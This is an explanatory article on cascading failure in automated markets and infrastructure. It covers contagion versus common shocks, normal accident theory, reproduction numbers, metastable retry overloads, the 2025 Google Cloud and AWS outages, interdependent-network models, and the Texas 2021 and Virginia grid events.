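# Cascade risk in automated markets: how one agent's failure can overload the wider system

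## How a failure can spread through an automated market

In an automated market, programs make most of the decisions to buy, sell or allocate, while people set the limits and review the results afterwards. Banks, retailers, power companies and computing firms use such programs. An agent is a program with authority to place orders, accept offers or allocate resources for someone. An AI agent is one whose decisions come from a learned model, such as a large language model. Agents respond to one another's orders and prices, so one agent's error can reach others before any person has seen it. Economists study this danger as systemic risk, and engineers as cascading failure.

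In a hypothetical case, a retailer's purchasing program misreads a stock count and orders 40,000 phone chargers instead of 400. The wholesaler's program accepts the order, commits its whole stock, raises its price and orders more from the factory. Purchasing programs at three other retailers detect the higher price and order early in case of a shortage. All of this can happen within seconds. By the time an employee cancels the original order, the wholesaler owes the factory for chargers that nobody wants, and the three competitors have bought at a price that is about to fall. The failure spreads even though every program except the first works as its designers intended.

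### What the agents do

In securities trading, agents send orders to an exchange, which keeps them in an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell arranged by price. An agent that wants to trade at once takes the best offer on the other side of the book. A large enough order uses up several offers and moves the price. Market makers are firms that keep offers on both sides and earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. They supply much of a market's liquidity, which is the amount traders can buy or sell without moving the price far. Many traders trade with borrowed money or use contracts that can lose more than they cost. These traders must leave a deposit, called margin, against possible losses, and must add to it when prices move against them.

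Cloud computing companies rent out processing power. Their agents assign jobs to machines, spread incoming requests across servers and switch on more servers when traffic rises. In power dispatch, a grid operator's program decides every few minutes which power stations should run and how hard, so that supply matches demand without overloading the lines. In both fields the quantity to watch is the capacity margin, which is how much more load a unit can carry and is unrelated to a trader's margin. Stock replenishment is simpler, since a program just compares the goods on hand and on order with a sales forecast and buys more when the total falls below a set level.

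### Contagion and common shocks

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier failures cause later ones. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one agent or market to another that would otherwise have stayed sound. A common shock is one outside event that hits many agents at once, with no failure spreading between them. Contagion and a common shock can look the same to an outside observer, because either can make several firms fail on the same afternoon.

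The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the second agent would have failed if the first had not, with everything else unchanged. In the charger case, the wholesaler would have operated normally if the order had been for 400 units, so contagion caused its loss.

Suppose two retailers buy forecasts from the same data company, and a misplaced decimal point in the feed leads both purchasing programs to order ten times what the shops can sell. Both firms go bankrupt. The second would have gone bankrupt even if the first had caught the error, so this is a common shock, which needs a different remedy from a failure that spreads from one firm to another. Limiting dealings between the two retailers would not fix the feed, but a second source of forecasts, or a check that rejects a tenfold jump in demand, could have saved both.

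The test can give the wrong result when a failure has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two customers collapse on the same day, and losing either one would have ruined their supplier. If only one customer had survived, the supplier would still have failed, so testing each customer separately wrongly rules out both as causes. The analyst has to imagine that both customers survived.

Shocks and contagion also work together. *Systemic Risk with Exchangeable Contagion* (2015), a study of European banks, separates them in its equations. A cluster of d borrowers faces d + 1 shocks, one for each borrower and one that brings them all down at once. Pure common shock and pure contagion are the extremes, and the mixed cases between them are of most interest. *An SPDE Model for Systemic Risk with Endogenous Contagion* (2018) simulates a banking system with and without contagion. A shared shock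 started the decline, but the entire weaker group of banks defaulted only when contagion was switched on. Without contagion, the group dipped slightly because of its common exposures and then recovered comfortably.

Nobody can rerun a day in a real market without one firm's failure to see what would have changed, and the records are often too coarse to show it. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, analysed counts of corporate defaults from 1920 to 2023 from the credit-rating agency Moody's. The data contain only one total per year and don't show which firms did business with each other. A model with no contagion, in which a shared economic factor moves every firm's risk together, fitted the totals better than either of two contagion models.

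Mori then let the shared conditions vary from year to year and added contagion. In one version the danger is cumulative, so if each failed firm can bring down any given survivor with probability q, then k initial defaults bring that survivor down with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. This version still improved the fit substantially for all firms together and for speculative-grade firms, which have weaker credit ratings. The evidence was weaker for investment-grade firms. Another version, in which a single infectious default exposes every firm to the same danger, explained little beyond what changing economic conditions could explain. The cumulative result held under a more flexible model of those conditions, but it rests on 104 yearly totals, and very different mechanisms can produce nearly the same totals, so a richer model might still account for it without contagion.

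### Tight coupling

A failure can spread only through a link, and some links leave more time than others for a correction. The sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory he first set out in 1984.

The first dimension, interaction, ranges from linear to complex. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, and two small faults there can combine in ways no designer foresaw. The second dimension, coupling, ranges from loose to tight. In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers may understand the failure of a part but be unable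 to isolate it. A university can find another teacher or retract a mistaken decision, which makes it loosely coupled even though it is complex.

Perrow argued that a system with both complex interaction and tight coupling will eventually have a "normal" accident, meaning one that is rare but unavoidable given the design. His model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four failures, each easy to handle alone, combined and melted over half of the reactor core. He counted banking among the systems his theory covers, and thought global financial markets had probably joined them recently. He also argued that such systems are hard to organise because they need both a central authority that can see the whole system, to manage fast processes, and people close to the fault who are free to improvise, to deal with unexpected interactions.

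In a market, tight coupling means a link with so little slack or delay that a disturbance arrives before anyone can intervene. The wholesaler was tightly coupled to the factory because its program reordered at once. If the program had held its orders until the evening, somebody could have cancelled the mistaken order in time.

Critics object that nobody can measure complexity and tight coupling in advance. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticized Perrow's theory for vague definitions and for misclassifying whole industries. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and commercial flying was remarkably safe. He placed most manufacturing at the safe end, although oil refineries have high accident rates. Leveson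 and her co-authors also point out that Perrow conceded he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, using tight coupling to predict accidents is partly circular.

Others have made the same criticism. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it applies to only a very small category of accidents. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to supply the missing criteria for quantifying complexity in computer systems. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* also raises a logical problem. A system with no accidents so far could still have one tomorrow, so no safe system can count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

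The objection weakens the prediction more than the concept. Leveson and colleagues propose judging particular designs instead of industries. They consider air traffic control safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers, and the distance between aircraft leaves time to correct a mistake. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that Perrow was too pessimistic, since engineers can often choose simpler, looser designs if they accept some loss of efficiency. For a single market link, an engineer can measure in advance how long a bad order takes to reach the next agent and how long a check or a person needs to stop it, then compare the two. Complex interaction is harder to assess, because engineers can't list combinations that nobody has thought of.

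### The reproduction number

Coupling governs how quickly a failure crosses a link, but how far it spreads depends on how many further failures each one causes. Researchers quantify this with a measure borrowed from epidemiology. The comparison with disease is familiar in finance. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) describes a well-known speech in which Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, likened the 2007–08 financial crisis to the SARS epidemic of 2002–03.

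The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. A single failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. While R is below 1 the terms shrink, and the average total, with the first failure included, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

That gives 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. A small rise in R therefore adds far more failures when R is near 1 than when it is near zero. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula for the average size of a disease outbreak, and *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) derives it for networks of failing units. The derivation assumes a very large system in which each failed unit brings down others independently of the rest. The independence assumption fits markets poorly, because two funds that dump the same share at the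 same moment can ruin an owner who would have survived either sale alone.

Chain lengths also vary widely around the average of 10. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (the standard choice for independent, individually unlikely events), about four chains in ten at R = 0.9 stop at the first failure, and a few long chains raise the average to 10. Epidemiologists call these "stuttering chains", and *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* describes them as bound to die out as long as R stays below 1.

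When R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and failures can keep spreading until agents, holdings or links run out, though they may also die out early. Where a failure starts can matter as much as the average, R. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* shows two simulated outbreaks among 50 people, with R at 1.5 and 2.5. Both spread until a large share of transmissions reached people who already had the infection. But if the outbreak with R at 1.5 had started with a different person, the same transmissions would have left only three people infected.

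In real systems, R varies as a cascade proceeds. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 power-line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted a new cascade after a gap of more than an hour between outages, and a new stage after a gap of more than a minute. R averaged 0.29 over all stages, which gives a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one. But it rose from 0.18 at the first step to 0.38 and then 0.52, and levelled off near 0.75, for which the formula gives a total of 4. Most cascades ended almost at once, and those that continued became harder to stop. Dobson and Carreras concluded that reducing the spread in the early stages does most to prevent long cascades.

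Such estimates don't apply the counterfactual test, so they would count a storm that knocks out three lines over ten minutes as a three-stage cascade, even though no line caused another's failure. The rise in R may also be partly due to selection, if the cascades that reach a fifth stage tend to be the ones that began on bad days.

The nearest equivalent from a securities market concerns price changes. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, studied a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1998 to 2010. They estimated how many further price changes each price change directly triggers. The ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007, which implies that outside news caused fewer than 30% of the later price changes and earlier price changes triggered the rest. The ratio measures how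 sensitive a market is to its own movements and doesn't count failures. The method also assumes that outside news arrives at a steady rate within windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so a burst of news could look like price changes triggering one another. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the technique, reports a debate over how best to estimate the ratio. The rise is suggestive, but the exact values are less reliable.

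### The routes

A failure can spread to other agents in several ways. When a server or a power line fails, its work moves to the units still running and may overload them. When two systems depend on each other, as a power grid and its communications network do, a fault can pass back and forth between them. A firm that cannot pay its debts causes losses for its lenders, which may then be unable to pay their own debts. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* calls this default contagion. A failure can also spread through prices when a firm in distress sells its holdings, because the sale lowers the value of the same holdings elsewhere and may push their owners into selling too. Mistaken orders can spread along a supply chain because each firm can take a neighbour's mistaken purchase for real demand, as the charger wholesaler did. Finally, agents that decide in similar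 ways, including AI agents built on the same model, may all make the same mistake at once. This is a common shock, and it becomes a cascade if their combined trades begin to ruin firms that had made no mistake.

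## When a failed unit's work moves to the others

Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests per second, and a program divides incoming requests equally among them. When each server receives 80 requests per second, the total is 800. If one server fails, the other nine receive about 88.9 each and keep working. When each server receives 92, the total is 920, and a failure leaves the other nine with about 102.2 each, which is over their limit. If overloaded servers stop working, the first failure then brings down all ten.

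The highest safe load is 90 requests per server, because 900 requests shared among nine servers come to exactly 100 each. In general, when n remaining units share the work equally, a group can handle one failure only if its units normally run at n/(n + 1) of their capacity or less. This limit is 90% when nine units remain and 99% when ninety-nine remain, so a large pool can run closer to capacity than a small one and still handle the loss of one unit.

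Often only some of the other units can take over the work, because only certain machines hold the right data or only certain lines reach the right place. Suppose the ten servers form a ring, and a failed server's work is split between its two neighbours. At a load of 80 per server, each neighbour rises to 120, and the safe level drops to two thirds of capacity. The overload also grows as it spreads. When the two neighbours fail, each has only one working server beside it, which adds 120 requests to its own 80 and reaches 200. The next pair reaches 280, the pair after that 360, and the last server receives all 800. An operator who watched only the average load would see 80% in both designs, even though only the ring is unsafe when one server fails.

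Under equal sharing, a small rise in load can change the reproduction number abruptly. At a load of 90, one failure directly causes no others, but at 91 it causes nine. The formula 1/(1 − R) doesn't help here because these servers all cross their limits together. Real servers differ in size and usually slow down before they stop, so the change is less sudden.

Cloud companies face the two-neighbour problem when they divide a region into zones, which are sites meant to fail separately. Google's europe-west2 region, in the United Kingdom, has three zones, so a failed zone's work can go only to the other two unless it leaves the region. On 20 October 2026 a power failure shut one of them. Google Cloud (2026) reports that automatic rerouting began nine minutes later and used up the available processing capacity in the two working zones. Customers in those zones also experienced queues and errors,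 and there weren't enough machines for the programs that normally add them when work arrives. But customers of the database service Bigtable who kept copies in several zones switched over as planned, because the working copies had enough spare capacity. The transferred work was only part of the trouble, since some programs in the working zones also depended on replies from the failed one.

The company had made room in advance during an earlier emergency. When a data centre in the same region overheated in July 2022, Google Cloud (2022) shut down 42% of the region's preemptible machines, which customers rent cheaply because the company may reclaim them. This reduced the heat in the affected zone and freed capacity in the other two zones to take on its work.

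### Overload in a network

Most networks are less regular than a ring, and some units carry far more than others. In 2002 Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a simple model of overload in such networks. At each step, every node sends one unit of traffic to every other node along the shortest route. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

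capacity = (1 + a) × initial load,

where a is the spare capacity as a fraction of the initial load. A server with a load of 80 and a capacity of 100 has a = 0.25.

Motter and Lai removed one node and recalculated all the shortest routes. They then removed every node whose new load exceeded its capacity and recalculated the routes, repeating this until no node was overloaded. They measured the damage by the share of nodes still in the largest connected part of the network.

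The result depended mostly on which node failed first. In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where most nodes had few links and a few had very many, losing a randomly chosen node usually did little harm. With a = 0.2, losing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even at a = 1, where every node could carry twice its normal load, losing such a node shrank the largest connected part by more than 20%. Networks in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades, even with a as low as 0.05.

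The nodes with the most links aren't always the most dangerous to lose. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, removing a heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size even at a = 1, while removing the nodes with the most links caused no large cascade. Motter and Lai mention financial markets as an example of a complex network, but they tested only simulated networks, the internet and this grid.

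Load is an imperfect predictor of cascade size too. *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks* (2022) ran the same model on a standard 118-node test grid and found that two nodes with similar loads could start cascades of completely different sizes. The damage may also appear far from the first failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the model to the links of a power network and concluded that checking only the area around a broken link is not enough to judge its effects.

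The model leaves out much of how real systems behave. It sends load along the shortest routes, but electric current divides among all available paths according to physical laws, and a purchasing program may choose a supplier by price. The model also gives every node the same proportional margin, although an engineer can give a busy node more. Overloaded nodes disappear immediately and permanently, so there is no slowing down, repair or intervention by an operator. A failed node also stops sending and receiving, which removes its own demand from the network, whereas the customers of a failed cloud server still need service.

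### Retries and metastable failure

Customers' programs may even send requests more often. A program that gets no reply within a set time, called the timeout, usually sends the request again. This retry helps when an occasional message is lost, but it adds work when the server is already slow.

For example, a server might be able to handle 100 requests per second and receive 80, from programs that retry each request up to three times. If the server freezes long enough for every request to time out, each request can produce four attempts, the original and three retries, so the load can rise to 320 attempts per second. When the server recovers, it has a long queue, which it works through in order at 100 attempts per second. By the time it reaches each attempt, the sender has given up on it and sent another. All of the server's capacity goes to answers that arrive too late to be used, so the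 senders keep retrying and the overload continues after the freeze has ended.

The server handled a demand of 80 before the freeze, but the same demand now keeps it from recovering. If it keeps processing abandoned requests, its queue will shrink only when attempts fall below 100, which requires demand to fall below 25. Longer retry delays, load shedding (refusing some requests) and software circuit breakers can weaken this loop.

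Retries multiply when one service calls another. If a request passes through three services in turn and the caller at each step makes up to four attempts, the last service can receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts for one original request. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a milder example: a service that normally handles 300 queries per second receives 280 new ones and 280 retries, or 560 in all. It also cites a finding that default retry settings can raise computing resource use to more than ten times the normal level.

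*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this kind of breakdown in general terms. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The system stays busy but completes very little useful work. The paper calls a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it works normally but could get stuck in overload. In the example, the server is stable below a demand of 25 and vulnerable between 25 and 100. The freeze is the trigger, and the retries are what the paper calls the sustaining effect.

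Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which can handle only a tenth of them.

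To find out how often such failures occur, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud companies and smaller firms, and found 21 that described metastable failures (the paper's abstract gives 22). Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty code or settings, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and around 35% of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load. Many incidents had more than one trigger. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. In over 55% of the cases, engineers directly reduced the load to restore service.

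The survey also widened the original account to include triggers that reduce a system's capacity without any increase in demand, such as a new version of a program that runs less efficiently. The sustaining effect can also reduce capacity. Huang and colleagues found a case at Twitter in which garbage collection, which frees a program's memory, took up processing power and kept the system from recovering.

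These percentages come from a small, selected group of cases, because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages. The researchers had to use their own judgement where a report gave few details, and they marked several cases as only plausible. They found that metastable failures caused at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade, but that share can't be applied to computer failures in general. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

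Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues on metastable failures but thought they had overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Predicting these failures in a particular system is harder, and Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown ones an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing theory with simulators and working imitations of a service, and shows on one example how an engineer could predict the conditions under which the service becomes vulnerable.

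### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Two large outages in 2025 show how such overloads develop in automated systems. The evidence comes from the operators' own reports, which give detailed timelines but few load measurements.

The Google outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and falls within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy, which reads the rules from a regional database. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report, which traces the first fault to code that engineers added on 29 May. They released it one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of rule arrived, so the gradual release never tested it.

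At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new rule with blank fields entered the database, and the system copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Up to this point the outage was a common shock, because every copy of Service Control received the same bad data and ran the same faulty code. The copies in Europe would have crashed even if those in America had rejected the rule.

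Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had finished switching off the faulty check everywhere, and the smaller regions began to recover. In some larger regions, including us-central1, the recovery itself caused an overload, because many Service Control tasks restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed.

Recovery took longer because Service Control had no randomized exponential backoff, a method that makes programs wait for increasing and slightly different times before they try again. Engineers had to limit the number of tasks that could start and send some of the database traffic elsewhere. All other regions had recovered by 12:48 p.m., but the incident ended at 1:49 p.m., so us-central1 took about an hour longer (Google, 2025). The overload outlasted the faulty check, as in a metastable failure, but Google doesn't say whether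 failed restarts kept causing more restarts, which would be the sustaining effect.

Google posted its first public report about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers had lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud. In *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Ventrata, a company that runs online checkouts, reported problems with orders and payments.

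### Amazon Web Services, 19 and 20 October 2025

The AWS outage lasted more than five times as long as the fault that started it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the company's Northern Virginia region. Engineers had corrected the first fault by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m.

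That fault concerned DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan for these addresses, and three others, working independently, put the plans into effect. On 19 October one of the three ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main DynamoDB record, another program had installed a much newer plan. The slow program overwrote the new plan with its old one. The faster program then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the service. The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

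Programs that needed DynamoDB could no longer connect to it. One of them managed the physical servers behind EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. This manager keeps a lease, a temporary record of control, for each server and renews it every few minutes. Without DynamoDB it couldn't complete the renewals, and the leases expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running kept working, but the manager couldn't place new ones on a server whose lease had expired.

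When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to restore the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of a metastable failure because the repeated attempts kept the manager from making progress after the trigger had gone. Customers who asked for new machines received "insufficient capacity" errors even though the physical servers were still there, because the allocation program could not assign work to them.

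Recovery took longer because AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected parts of the manager. The restarts cleared its queues, and by 5:28 a.m. it had restored every lease. The limits on new requests stayed in place, so some customers still couldn't start machines.

The backlog then moved to the program that sends network settings to new machines. By 6:21 a.m., that program was falling behind on hours of delayed changes. New machines started but couldn't connect to the network properly. The program returned to normal speed at 10:36 a.m., five hours after the server manager recovered.

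Those delays disrupted load balancers, which spread requests across a customer's machines. AWS checks the load balancers and the machines behind them, and automatically removes any that appear unhealthy. Some new machines failed their checks only because their network settings had not arrived. They passed the next check, returned to service and then failed again. These repeated removals and returns overloaded the checking system, and its delays led other automation to take whole zones out of use for some customers. As in the ten-server example, each remaining machine had to carry more load, although here the removed machines were often working. If the remaining machines couldn't carry the full load, connections failed. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, which brought the healthy capacity back into service and ended the connection errors.

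## When two systems need each other to run

In the AWS outage, failures spread mostly in one direction, from a database to the programs that relied on it. When two systems need each other to run, which is called mutual dependence, damage can also return to the system where it started. For example, a power grid supplies electricity to a communications network, which carries the signals that control the power stations. If a storm stops a few power stations, some communications equipment loses electricity. Power stations that the storm missed may then lose their control signals and stop too, which cuts power to more of the communications equipment.

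### Damage that passes back and forth

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) introduced the standard model of this process. The model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither partner can work without the other. To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected group in its own network, so a power station cut off from the main grid counts as failed. In the simplest version, links join nodes at random, and the average number of links per node is called the average degree, k.

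Suppose k is 4 in both networks and 40% of the nodes in A fail at random. For very large networks, the model's equations predict that these failures cut some surviving nodes off from the main group, leaving 53% of A working. Every node in B whose partner has failed then stops, which cuts off other nodes in B and leaves 43% of B working. The failures then spread back to A. Because A's links connect different pairs of nodes than B's do, the new failures break up parts of A that survived the first round, leaving 39% of A working.

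The next two rounds leave 36% and 34%. The loss per round shrinks to about 1.4 percentage points by the eighth round, as if the cascade were dying out, but then grows again, and the last large group breaks up in the fifteenth round. If A had not depended on B, the damage would have stopped after the first round, with 53% of A working. If 35% of A had failed at the start instead of 40%, the cascade would have stopped with 46% of each network working.

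To see why so small a difference matters, let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and S the share still working at the end. For one network alone,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)),

and for two networks that depend on each other,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. A node in the paired system needs such a link in both networks, so the second equation squares the expression.

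When S is small, the bracket is close to kS. The single-network equation then becomes S ≈ pkS, so a small working group can just hold together when pk = 1. This puts the threshold at p = 1/k, or 0.25 when k is 4, and the working group shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls towards it. In the paired system the right-hand side becomes roughly pk²S². Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so a small working group cannot sustain itself. Below p = 2.4554/k, which is about 0.61 when k is 4, the equation has no non-zero solution. At that threshold 1.2564/k of the nodes, or about 31%, still work, and slightly more initial damage reduces this to zero.

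In the model, paired networks with a few very well-connected nodes withstand random failures less well than paired networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. The opposite is usually true of single networks. A well-connected node fails when its partner does, and that partner may be poorly connected. For the same average number of links per node, a network with such hubs must also have more nodes with few links, and these are easy to cut off.

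### How far the model applies

Few real systems depend on each other so completely. Some power stations can run without outside signals, and some communications sites have their own generators. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a share of the nodes in each network depend on the other. They found that weaker dependence makes the collapse gradual. When both networks had the same average degree and every node in B depended on A, B's working share shrank steadily to zero, instead of dropping suddenly, if fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depended on B. Damage still cascaded back and forth between the networks.

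That 21% isn't a general safety limit. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examined lattices, in which nodes link only to their nearest neighbours, like the crossings on squared paper. Any dependence between two lattices made their collapse abrupt. A single lattice held together if at least 59% of its nodes survived the initial failure, but two fully dependent lattices needed 83%. Power lines and cables also connect mainly nearby places, although no real grid is a regular lattice.

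A more basic objection is to the rule that a node works as long as it is connected to the main group. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well connections alone predict blackouts. They simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern American grid and measured the damage in three ways. The first two measures, the average distance between points and connectivity loss (how many generators each point could no longer reach), used only the map of connections. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation where electricity followed approximate physical laws, overloaded lines switched off, and operators cut demand when supply fell short.

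The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.48 across all the simulations, and 0.21 when the initial failures were random, as they are in Buldyrev's model. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. A map of connections can make a grid look safer than it is, because overloads spread through lines that are still connected. Hines and colleagues tested single grids, so they didn't measure the error for two dependent systems. But a model that is inaccurate for one grid is unlikely to give a reliable threshold for a grid paired with another system, so the figure of 0.61 is best read as a property of random networks.

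### How much connection is best

Connections can also protect a system by giving excess load somewhere to go. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this with a sandpile model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Grains of load fall on random nodes, and when a node reaches its limit it passes one grain to each neighbour, which may push that neighbour to its limit too. Each overloaded node overloads about one more on average, so the reproduction number is close to 1. Most cascades are small, but a few cover almost the whole network.

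The main simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes each, and every node had three links within its own network. Large cascades, which overloaded more than half of one network, were rarest when about 7.5% of the nodes also had a link to the other network. They were then about 70% less likely than when the networks had almost no links between them. Adding links helped at first because the neighbouring network mostly absorbed the extra load, but further links let load return more easily and let the neighbour's own cascades cross over more often.

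The number of links between the networks that was best for one network wasn't best for both together. The largest cascades across the whole system grew as the researchers added links, mainly because each new link added capacity and therefore more load that a cascade could release. When they redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, these cascades hardly grew. The best number of links may also differ between the two networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best with links at about 5% of its nodes and the larger-capacity network with links at about 30%. Small cascades were rarest with no links between the networks at all.

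These results are consistent with Buldyrev's because the links do different jobs. Links in the sandpile model carry away excess load, while links in Buldyrev's model carry a supply that a node needs to function. Two grids may benefit from sharing load even if each would be safer with its own control system. The 7.5% figure is specific to the simulated networks. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on two real grids in the southeastern United States, which had eight links between them, and found that adding eight more made large cascades in one grid smaller. But the load still moved by sandpile rules, which ignore the physics of electricity.

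### Texas, February 2021

Gas and electricity in Texas depend on each other in the way these models describe. Gas-fired power stations made up about half of the generating fleet of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid. Gas wells and processing plants, in turn, need electricity. Both supplies failed together during a severe freeze in February 2021.

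At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT began ordering power cuts because too many power stations had stopped. At one point its operators had nine minutes to keep roughly 17,000 more megawatts of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 people died during the freeze, mostly from causes connected with the outages.

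Federal energy regulators carried out the official investigation jointly with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's power grids. According to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the power cuts also reached gas facilities and reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Local power companies had lists of critical users to protect, such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities surveyed weren't on them. ERCOT had not anticipated that its cuts would reduce the gas supply.

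The cold itself did more damage than this loop. Across Texas and neighbouring states, freezing weather caused 58% of the fall in gas production, through frozen equipment, precautionary shutdowns and icy roads that kept crews away. Loss of electricity caused 23.5% (the source also gives 21.5% in the same passage). That share overstates the loop's effect, because the weather directly cut off power to some gas facilities, and the records don't separate those failures from the ordered cuts. Freezing also directly caused 44% of power stations' outages and reductions in output, compared with 27% caused by problems with the gas supply.

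The timing supports this. Of the gas-fired units with fuel problems, 60% had failed or lost output before ERCOT ordered any power cuts. At gas processing plants, loss of power accounted for 15% of the decline on 14 February and 21% on 17 February, after two days of cuts. The rise roughly indicates how much the loop added, although repairs and new storm damage also affected the figures.

Under the counterfactual test, Texas would still have run short of electricity if every gas facility had kept its power, because the shortage began before the power cuts. The cold was a common shock to both systems, and the loop made the shortage worse by an amount the investigators couldn't measure. NERC recommended protecting critical gas facilities from power cuts, which would weaken the loop but not stop wells from freezing.

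### Virginia, July 2024 and July 2026

A grid also depends on its customers, because supply and demand must match from moment to moment. If a large group of customers suddenly stops drawing power, the grid's frequency and voltage rise. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid without warning. Their own equipment disconnected them, whereas people had ordered the cuts in Texas.

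According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches cut the line off and then tried to reconnect it, because most such faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so each attempt caused another fault, making six in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

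Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the voltage drops. After a brief dip, a battery system usually returns the site to the grid almost at once. But some sites also had a program that counted dips. It was typically set to move the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keep it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours, out of about 1,500 megawatts lost in all.

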